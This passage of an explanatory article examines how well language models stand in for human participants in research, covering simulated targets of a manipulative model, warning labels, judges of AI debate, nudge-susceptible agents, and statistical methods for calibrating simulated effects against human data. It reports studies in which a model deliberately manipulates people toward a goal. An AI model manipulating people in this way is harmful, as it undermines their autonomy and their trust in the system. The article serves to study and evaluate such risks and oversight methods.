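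In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), people who talked with a manipulative model moved an average of 15.3 points towards its goal, with a standard deviation of 25. If these shifts follow a bell curve, about 16 percent of people moved by more than 40 points. Suppose a simulated sample has the same average but only 24 percent of the human spread, as GPT-5.4's survey answers did in Singapore. Only about two in 100,000 simulated people would then move by more than 40 points, and a study using this sample would miss the most serious harm.

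### Testing a warning label

A simulated target that overreacts to persuasion makes the persuading model look more dangerous than it is. The same target may also overreact to warnings, which could make them look more protective than they are. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, an interface that pointed out manipulative tactics during the conversation reduced the average shift from 15.3 to 3.3 points, an effect size (d) of about 0.5.

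The table compares this result with three invented stand-ins.

| | Shift without the warning | Shift with the warning | Apparent benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 15.3 | 3.3 | 12.0 |
| Reacts twice as strongly to everything | 30.6 | 6.6 | 24.0 |
| Reacts twice as strongly to persuasion only | 30.6 | 18.6 | 12.0 |
| Reacts 25 percent more strongly to the warning only | 15.3 | 0.3 | 15.0 |

The second row shows the correct percentage reduction but overstates both the danger and the benefit of the warning. The last row is the most worrying for safety because it makes a fairly good warning look like a complete solution. A developer might then release a manipulative model with a warning label as the only safeguard.

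Models may overreact to warnings in particular, because a warning indicates the sensible response, much as naming the experiment did for gpt-oss-120B. People may also skim a label or get used to it, while a model processes it in full every time. Running the same warning experiment on people and on simulated targets would test this directly.

### Judges of debates between stronger models

One proposal for supervising very capable systems is debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers and a less capable judge decides which answer is right. Proponents hope that a lie is harder to defend than to refute. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, where a single model argues for one answer, which may be wrong.

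In the study by Rahman and colleagues, 68 people judged claims about COVID-19 after debates between two copies of GPT-4o. Their accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent. GPT-4o also judged the claims, using personas based on the participants' demographics and beliefs. Its accuracy was 77.3 percent when the debaters didn't know the persona and 78.5 percent when they did.

The first figure is the fairer comparison, because the debaters didn't know about the human judges either. People were wrong in 29.9 percent of cases and the personas in 22.7 percent, so the simulation missed about a quarter of the errors. The personas may have made fewer errors because they knew more, or because they varied less than people do. On the bell curve used for the framing results, personas that leaned towards the truth as much as people on average, but varied only 70 percent as much, would be wrong 23 percent of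 the time. If they varied a third as much, they would be wrong 6 percent of the time, and the simulation would miss most of the people who would be fooled.

The personas also made their mistakes on different claims than the human judges did. After debate, the two agreed in 66.1 percent of cases, compared with the roughly 61 percent expected from their accuracies if their errors were independent. The simulation is therefore a poor guide to which false claims would fool people.

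Carro and colleagues found a case where exaggeration reverses the conclusion. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about developments such as supersonic aircraft and nuclear fusion. Some judges held a false general belief, for example that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft, and others held the true one. Human judges brought their own beliefs, while Claude Sonnet 4, also acting as a judge, was given its belief in the prompt. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of the debate. The table shows how accurate the judges were before and after it.

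| General belief | People | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| True | 61.7% → 70.2% | 91.4% → 93.4% |
| False | 20.0% → 44.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% |
| Difference, in points | 41.7 → 25.8 | 78.3 → 85.4 |

Before the debate, the general belief affected Claude almost twice as much as it affected people. Debate then weakened this effect in people and strengthened it in Claude. A researcher who tested only the simulated judges would conclude that debate can't correct mistaken beliefs, although people's overall accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent.

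The human groups had only 45 and 47 members, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Claude may also have played a stubborn believer because of its prompt, which included instructions to answer from an assigned perspective and to revise that perspective if the arguments were strong enough. Other models reacted differently. With the false belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5 to 20.2 percent, while GPT-5.2's fell from 16.7 to 5.6 percent.

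Without an assigned belief, Claude was right in 85.3 percent of cases before it read any debate, so it couldn't represent a person who doesn't know the answer. Panels of seven copies of the model were also not significantly more accurate than panels of three.

These results are also useful if developers plan to have weaker models supervise stronger ones, because what matters then is how accurate the model judges are, regardless of how closely they resemble people.

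### Nudges that work too well

A nudge, such as a box that is already ticked, steers people by changing how options appear without removing any of them. *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, 2026), a study led from the MIT Media Lab, compares how nudges affect language models and people. An earlier version is titled *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025).

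In the task, a player chooses among several baskets, each holding hidden quantities of prizes worth different numbers of points. Before choosing, the player can spend points to reveal a quantity. The human results come from an experiment published in 2023, and the models played a text version. *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports the following figures for the 14 models in its final study.

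| Nudge | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting the default basket | 88% | 99–100% in several models |
| Taking a random suggestion made early | 35% | Much higher in many models |
| Taking a suggestion made late | 25% | 7–13% in some models |
| Following a misleading highlight | 57% | 83–100% in most models |

In the 2025 version, people took early suggestions 37 percent of the time, while the eight models' rates ranged from 62 to 99 percent. With six baskets, a random choice would match the suggestion about 17 percent of the time. Measured from that level, the suggestion moved models roughly two to four times as much as people. Some increase is sensible, because the suggestion also revealed one of the basket's quantities for free.

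The result for defaults is weaker evidence than it looks, because the models in the 2025 version ran at temperature 0.2, which raises the odds of each choice to the fifth power. A model that would accept the default 88 percent of the time at temperature 1, the same rate as people, would accept it more than 99.99 percent of the time at 0.2. The low temperature may also have made the models' responses to suggestions more extreme, in either direction.

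The models didn't overreact to everything. When one kind of prize cost less to reveal, people looked at it first in 81 percent of games, and five of the eight models in the 2025 version did so less often than that. Unlike people, the models kept following the highlight when it pointed to a less useful prize.

Some reasoning models in the final study came closer to human sensitivity, but they did so inconsistently and used much more computation. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) tested agents that operate software through its visual interface. The agents chose a preselected product about 92 percent of the time without reasoning and 86 percent with extensive reasoning, compared with 50 percent when there was no nudge. Reasoning made them more susceptible to a second nudge, which was designed to work through reflection.

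Cherep focuses mainly on agents that shop or make decisions for someone, where oversensitivity is dangerous because a seller could exploit it. For researchers who use models as stand-ins for people, the same oversensitivity is a source of measurement error. A team could test a privacy-protecting default on simulated users, conclude that nearly everyone will keep it, and then find that many real users switch it off.

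### Models that expect people to be rational

Language models standing in for people can also understate human biases. Cherep and colleagues cite research by Liu and colleagues (2024) in which language models assumed that people make decisions more rationally than they do. A model that predicts human behaviour on this assumption will underestimate how often people fall for a bad argument or a misleading default.

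Chen and colleagues also had the models predict, as outside observers, whether a reply would change the mind of the Reddit post's author, rather than play the author themselves. All eight models expected more resistance to persuasion in this role. When playing the author, the models also gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility. A safety test that uses them as stand-ins for people could therefore underrate the danger of a manipulative model that works mainly through emotion.

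Scripted targets can have the same weakness. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) compares a bot programmed to respond rationally with people who play the same role. The bot changes its choice only when it receives relevant information, so tests that use it can't measure persuasion that works through rhetoric alone.

When a developer is deciding whether to release a model, underestimating persuasion is usually the more serious error, because it harms the people who use the model. Overestimating it can lead to needless restrictions, but the developer will often discover the mistake in a follow-up study with people. For warnings and other safeguards, overestimating the effect is usually more serious because it leaves people unprotected. Underestimating it may only lead a developer to add a second safeguard.

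### Planning a human study from a simulated effect

Even researchers who intend to test people may use a simulation to decide how many they need. For two equal groups, an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect at the 5 percent level (two-sided) requires roughly

n per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80 percent chance of detection, called the study's power. If a simulation gives a d of 1.0, the formula asks for about 16 participants per group. If the true d is 0.4, the study needs about 100.

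With 16 participants per group and a true d of 0.4, a study has only about a 20 percent chance of finding a significant result. If the study were testing whether a model manipulates people, the researchers would probably conclude that there is no evidence of a problem.

The fifth study would instead mislead by overestimating the effect, as selectively published studies do. Significant estimates would average about 0.9, which is more than twice the true effect but close to the simulated value of 1.0, so the human study would seem to confirm the simulation.

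Underestimating the effect is also a problem. If the simulated d is half the true value, the researchers would expose about four times as many participants to manipulative material as necessary.

Simulated participants can also mislead researchers who use them to plan a human study. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) tested systems that learn a user's writing style from corrections. With GPT-4o as the user, both learning systems improved after one text and then stopped improving, so Gröner and Chiou gave their human participants ten texts instead of 20. With people, one system improved significantly from beginning to end, and the other did not. The evidence is thin because only 30 of the 76 recruits remained in the analysis. Only eight of them used the system that improved, and those eight may have been getting tired.

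### Where the direction is enough

Some tests with simulated users only have to show that a failure can happen, so the size of an effect doesn't matter. If a simulated user gets an assistant to reveal another customer's address, the assistant has a fault, however rarely real customers would behave that way. But if a thousand polite simulated customers trigger no failure, the developer has learned little about whether impatient ones would.

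A model can also be useful if it only ranks options well, as in the earlier example of choosing between ten messages. *MirrorBench* (2026) cites SimulatorArena, a study in which simulated users ranked AI assistants much as people did in mathematics tutoring and document writing. In *Debatable Intelligence* (2025), some models that scored debate speeches agreed with human judges about as well as the judges agreed with one another, although strong models tended to give lower scores. Lower scores don't change the ranking if every speech is marked down by the same amount.

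The bare repetition ranked second among the persuaders, which suggests that a ranking can still mislead. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users to compare assistants broadly, then checking the ranking by having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks.

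## Checking and correcting simulated results against human data

A small human study can check a simulated ranking and also measure how far a simulated effect is off, so that researchers can correct it. The error varies too much for researchers to skip the human study and divide every simulated effect by two or three, the typical exaggeration in the 156 scenario experiments.

### Why dividing by two or three fails

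In some of the earlier experiments, simulated effects were more than eight times as large as the human effects. In one of the climate experiments, the effect on beliefs simulated by Claude Sonnet 5.5 was less than a fifth of the human effect, so halving it would increase the error. Division also can't create an effect that the model doesn't show or reverse one that goes in the wrong direction.

The broadest evidence comes from HumanStudy-Bench, the benchmark in *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*. Its developers picked 12 published studies from about 100 candidates, keeping hypotheses that later research with people supported. Ten models then took part under four kinds of instruction, with 6,588 simulated participants for each combination. Half of the simulated effects were missing or reversed, and many of the rest were far too large or too small.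 The benchmark scores agreement in size with

ECS = ρ × C

where ρ is the correlation between simulated and human effects across all the tests, and C drops below 1 when the simulated effects are too large or too small overall. Dividing every effect by the same number can improve C but leaves ρ unchanged. The best score was 0.292, where 1 would be perfect agreement. It came from GPT-5 Nano, which overstated some effects and understated others, so no single divisor would have corrected them all.

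The benchmark's human figures also have problems, because they come from the original studies. For example, people offer more money when the other player can refuse the split than when that player has no say. The original study found a d of 1.58 for this difference, but two later sources report about 0.4. A model that matched the later figure would count as showing less than half the human effect.

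The instructions given to the model also affect how well its results match human data. The benchmark's other score is the probability that the human and simulated data support the same conclusion about an effect. Giving Gemini 3 Flash personas with a life story, instead of no persona, raised this score from 0.50 to 0.67 for studies of individual judgment but lowered it from 0.51 to 0.20 for strategic games.

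Even within one experiment, a model may not simulate the same people in both conditions. A persona leaves most of a person's life open, and according to *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026), a model may fill in the gaps differently depending on the condition. For example, it might picture a richer customer when the product is expensive, although the description of the customer hasn't changed. Write μ(a, b) for the average answer to condition a from the kind of person the model pictures in condition b. The simulated difference is then

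μ(1, 1) − μ(0, 0) = [ μ(1, 1) − μ(0, 1) ] + [ μ(0, 1) − μ(0, 0) ]

The left-hand brackets contain a real effect of the condition on one kind of person, and the right-hand brackets a difference between two kinds of people, which can enlarge or shrink the result.

### Why resemblance in past studies isn't enough

Hullman and colleagues use the term "heuristic validation" for the common practice of showing that a model resembles people in some studies, then using its uncorrected answers in others. The resemblance may be a high correlation between human and simulated effects, or answers that judges can't tell apart from human ones. Such checks can expose a bad simulation, but they can't guarantee that the error will be small in the next experiment.

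One reason is that the model may have seen the earlier studies in training. Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 53 comparisons between models and people, only one of which included new scenarios.

Answers that look accurate can also produce a wrong effect. The error in a difference between two conditions is

error in the difference = average error in condition 1 − average error in condition 0

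If a model's ratings are a full point too high in both conditions, the difference between the conditions is still correct. If they are 0.25 points too high in one condition and 0.25 too low in the other, the average error is zero, but the difference is off by 0.5 points. Hullman and colleagues describe a computer simulation in which a model predicted 90 percent of the labels correctly. An analysis based on those labels was still off by about 30 percent, and its 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 percent of the time.

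Researchers can run a stricter check when they can list every version of a task, such as all combinations of budget and number of players in a game. They test people on a random sample of these versions, use half of the sample to choose the best prompt, and measure the model's accuracy on the other half. The result applies to the whole list, even if the model memorised some versions, but not to tasks outside it.

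Statistical calibration requires no such resemblance, because it corrects the simulation with human answers from the study at hand.

### Measuring the error and subtracting it

Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025), in *The Mixed Subjects Design*, propose combining a human sample with a larger number of simulated answers and treating the human answers as the standard. The simplest correction is

corrected effect = D(simulated, large group) − [ D(simulated, recruits) − D(real, recruits) ]

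where D is the raw difference between conditions and the recruits are the people who actually take part. The part in brackets is the simulation's error.

Suppose researchers recruit 200 people and randomly assign half to each condition. A model then answers for each recruit, based on that person's characteristics and condition. It also answers for 10,000 personas drawn from the same population.

| | Condition 0 | Condition 1 | Difference |
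|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated answers, 10,000 personas | 4.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Simulated answers, 200 recruits | 3.9 | 5.0 | 1.1 |
| Real answers, 200 recruits | 4.1 | 4.7 | 0.6 |
| Simulation's error | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Corrected averages | 4.2 | 4.7 | 0.5 |

The simulated difference of 1.0 becomes 1.0 − (1.1 − 0.6) = 0.5, slightly less than the 0.6 among the recruits themselves. This is because the correction allows for condition 0 having different people from the large group. The model gave the recruits in that condition an average of 3.9 instead of 4.0, so they seem to have been slightly less favourable by chance.

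To turn the corrected difference into an effect size, researchers should divide it by the human standard deviation, not the model's.

The correction works only if the recruits and the personas represent the same population and the researchers use the same model and prompt for both. An error measured on students may not apply to pensioners. Researchers also cannot reuse the 0.5 in their next experiment, because that would again assume that one study's error applies to another.

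*Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) gives a rule for when to abandon a simulation that will have to stand alone. Researchers should stop if its estimated error b is at least as large as Δ, the smallest effect they care about. In the example, the error of 0.5 is as large as the corrected effect, so the simulation alone would be useless for detecting an effect of that size. With a smaller error, the number of simulated answers needed grows in proportion to

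[ Δ / (Δ − |b|) ]²

An error half as large as the effect therefore quadruples the number. The procedure also rejects a model whose answers vary far more than people's, but it sets no limit for answers that vary too little, which is the more common problem.

### When simulated answers add precision

The correction should keep the estimate from being systematically too high or too low. Whether it also makes the estimate more precise than the human answers alone depends on how well the model predicts individual people. Better versions of the formula give the simulated answers a weight w:

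corrected effect = D(real, recruits) − w × [ D(simulated, recruits) − D(simulated, large group) ]

With w = 1, this is the same as the formula above. With w = 0, it ignores the model. At the best weight, the estimate is as precise as one from a purely human sample of size

n / [ 1 − r² × N / (n + N) ]

where n is the number of recruits and N the number of additional personas. The correlation r shows how closely the simulated answers follow the real ones from person to person within a condition. With 200 recruits and 10,000 personas, the result is as follows:

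| Correlation r | Equivalent number of people |
|---|---|
| 0 | 200 |
| 0.1 | 202 |
| 0.3 | 219 |
| 0.5 | 265 |
| 0.7 | 385 |
| 0.9 | 971 |

This r is measured across participants, whereas the correlation of 0.85 between GPT-4's predicted effects and the real ones is measured across experiments. A model can predict which experiments have large effects without being able to predict which participants will give high ratings. If every call uses the same prompt, the simulated answers contain no information about individuals, so apart from sampling noise, the correction returns the human difference, 0.6 in the example, however many calls the researchers make.

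Exaggerated answers do little harm to calibration, because the correlation r doesn't depend on their scale and the weight adjusts for it. A narrow spread also does little harm, as long as the simulated answers still track real differences between people. Raising the temperature brings the spread closer to that of human answers, but it lowers r by adding variation unrelated to the person. Calibration therefore works best with the model's best guess for each person, even though those guesses vary less than real answers.

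The weight w matters when the predictions are poor. If simulated answers vary as much as human ones and correlate with them at r = 0.35, setting w = 1 makes the variance of the estimate about 30 percent larger than using the human answers alone.

Real gains have been small so far. Hullman and colleagues report that Broska and colleagues combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 simulated ones. The result was as precise as a study with at most 11,275 people, which corresponds to an r of about 0.35. In two large surveys, another team gained up to 14 percent.

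Whether this is worthwhile depends largely on the size of the study. In *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package*, van Loon and Kanopka (2026) assume that a human answer costs $5 and a simulated one costs a cent. At those prices, the 1,275 additional people would have cost $6,375, and the simulated answers about $1,100. In a study with 200 recruits and the same r, 10,200 simulated answers would cost $102 and replace about 27 people, at $135.

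The same guide has a more impressive example, in which $5,000 buys either a sample of 1,000 people or a mixed sample as precise as about 1,900 people. But the data are invented, and the simulated answers correlate with the real ones at roughly 0.64 in one condition and 0.77 in the other. The guide also uses these data to compare seven valid formulas, whose estimates range from 0.15 to 0.50 when the true effect is 0.3. Researchers should therefore choose the formula before they see the results.

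Lowe, Sales and Gagnon-Bartsch (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials*, treated each model prediction as one more known characteristic of a real case, like age, and added no simulated participants. When they asked GPT-4o-mini which of 1,003 defendants would reoffend, it predicted that none would, and a prediction that never varies can't improve precision. They then showed it two defendants at a time, asked which was more likely to reoffend, and counted how often it picked each one. These counts recovered differences between defendants that the direct answers had missed.

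Their largest gain came from a trial that tested whether free access to a paper increases how often other researchers cite it. In one setting, adding the model's comparisons of the papers' abstracts improved precision as much as enlarging the sample by nearly 50 percent would have. Most of the benefit came from turning text into numbers, so this result doesn't show that models can predict people's reactions equally well.

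Researchers can also compare a language model with an ordinary prediction program trained on human answers. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) measures how many human answers the program needs to predict as well as the language model. If a pilot study already supplies that many answers, the language model may be unnecessary.

### Personas built from interviews

A better simulation would make calibration more useful by raising r. One way to improve a simulation is to give the model detailed information about real individuals. Hullman and colleagues describe a project that simulated 1,000 people from in-depth interviews. The simulations reproduced people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans, 85 percent as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. If people repeated 80 percent of their answers, the simulations would match 68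 percent.

That is a good result for opinions, but it doesn't mean the simulations react realistically to an experiment. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports*, effects were still typically about five times too large when the model had both an interview and survey answers. People's interviews include a lot about what they think, but little about how much their answers would shift if one sentence in the experiment changed.

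Invented life stories are less promising. In HumanStudy-Bench, adding demographic details to the instruction to act as a participant raised the average agreement score by 0.034 and helped eight of the ten models. Adding a life story to the demographics had almost no effect on average, though agreement improved noticeably for 15 of the 45 hypotheses and worsened noticeably for 11. An invented story also contains no information about any actual recruit, so there is no reason to expect it to raise r.

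### Centaur and the rewording test

Another approach is to train a model further on human choices. Centaur, the model that lacked the chat version's biases in the moral dilemmas, is the best-known attempt. Its developers trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on about 10 million responses from 160 psychology experiments. They say it can predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment that someone can describe in words.

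The developers tested Centaur on participants and whole experiments left out of its training, and measured how much probability it gave to each choice people actually made. Centaur's internal activity also predicted brain scans better than the original Llama's did, which the developers took as a sign that the training had taught it something general.

Schröder and colleagues tested Centaur and other models on 30 moral scenarios, in which small changes in wording greatly changed the meaning. All the models saw examples of rated scenarios before they answered.

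| | People | Llama 3.1 70B | Centaur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with people, original wording | – | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Correlation with people, new wording | – | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Correlation between the two versions | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Average change in rating, in points | 2.20 | 1.18 | 1.25 |

Centaur's match with people fell from 0.99 to 0.61 when the wording changed, and its training on human choices made little difference. Random error in the human averages can't explain the drop, since each version had roughly 187 raters. The 95 percent interval around 0.61 runs from about 0.3 to 0.8, well below 0.99. Centaur also understated the effect rather than exaggerating it, as its ratings moved only 57 percent as far as people's did.

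Schröder and colleagues chose the new wordings to expose this weakness, and some describe odd behaviour, such as helping an elderly neighbour paint his dog. The test therefore shows that Centaur can fail badly on new material, but it does not measure how often Centaur would fail in ordinary experiments. Because such failures are possible, a correlation of 0.99 on published scenarios is a poor reason to skip the human sample.

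### Simulating a study before recruiting people

Researchers can also limit simulations to choosing which hypotheses to test on people. This avoids treating simulated answers as evidence about humans, but it may not save much work. Suppose 10 of 100 hypotheses are true. At GPT-4's rates in the scenario experiments, about 8 of the true ones and 64 of the false ones would produce a significant result. Only about 11 percent of the hypotheses with significant results would be true, compared with 10 percent if researchers chose at random. Even if half of the false effects went in the wrong direction and researchers discarded them, the share would be only about 19 percent.

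Simulated participants are safer to use for finding faults in a questionnaire. Hazra, Clark and colleagues (2026), in *UnexpectedParrots*, had 50 simulated participants reason through a draft study before answering. One question asked how often people had seen AI-generated content online. Some simulated participants answered "rarely" because they doubted they could recognise it, which showed that the question mixed exposure to AI content with the ability to recognise it. Such answers are useful even if no real person would give those exact ones, because the researchers can judge for themselves whether the question is ambiguous.

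### What to report

A study with simulated participants should report the mean and standard deviation in each condition, along with the raw difference between conditions and Cohen's d. If human data exist, it should also report the simulated difference divided by the human standard deviation. For choices between two options, it should report the share of responses choosing each option and the model's sampling temperature.

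The study should also use several wordings and more than one model, and report the full range of results. The anchoring experiment with 2,430 defensible set-ups shows how easily a single set-up can mislead. Schröder and colleagues recommend recording every prompt, model version and setting. Researchers should also choose their main set-up in advance, since simulated studies are easy to repeat until one gives the desired result.

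To test for recall, at least one version should keep the structure of the published experiment but use invented content. A model that has learned a general script for such experiments can still produce the effect with new content, so it also helps to include a comparison in which people are known to show no effect. If the model shows an effect in that comparison, it is probably too sensitive to any change in the prompt.

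Any claim about the size of an effect in people needs a human sample from the same experiment. The report should give the human-only estimate alongside the corrected one, with the number of participants and the correlation between their real and simulated answers. If the two estimates are equally precise, the simulated answers have added nothing to the human data.
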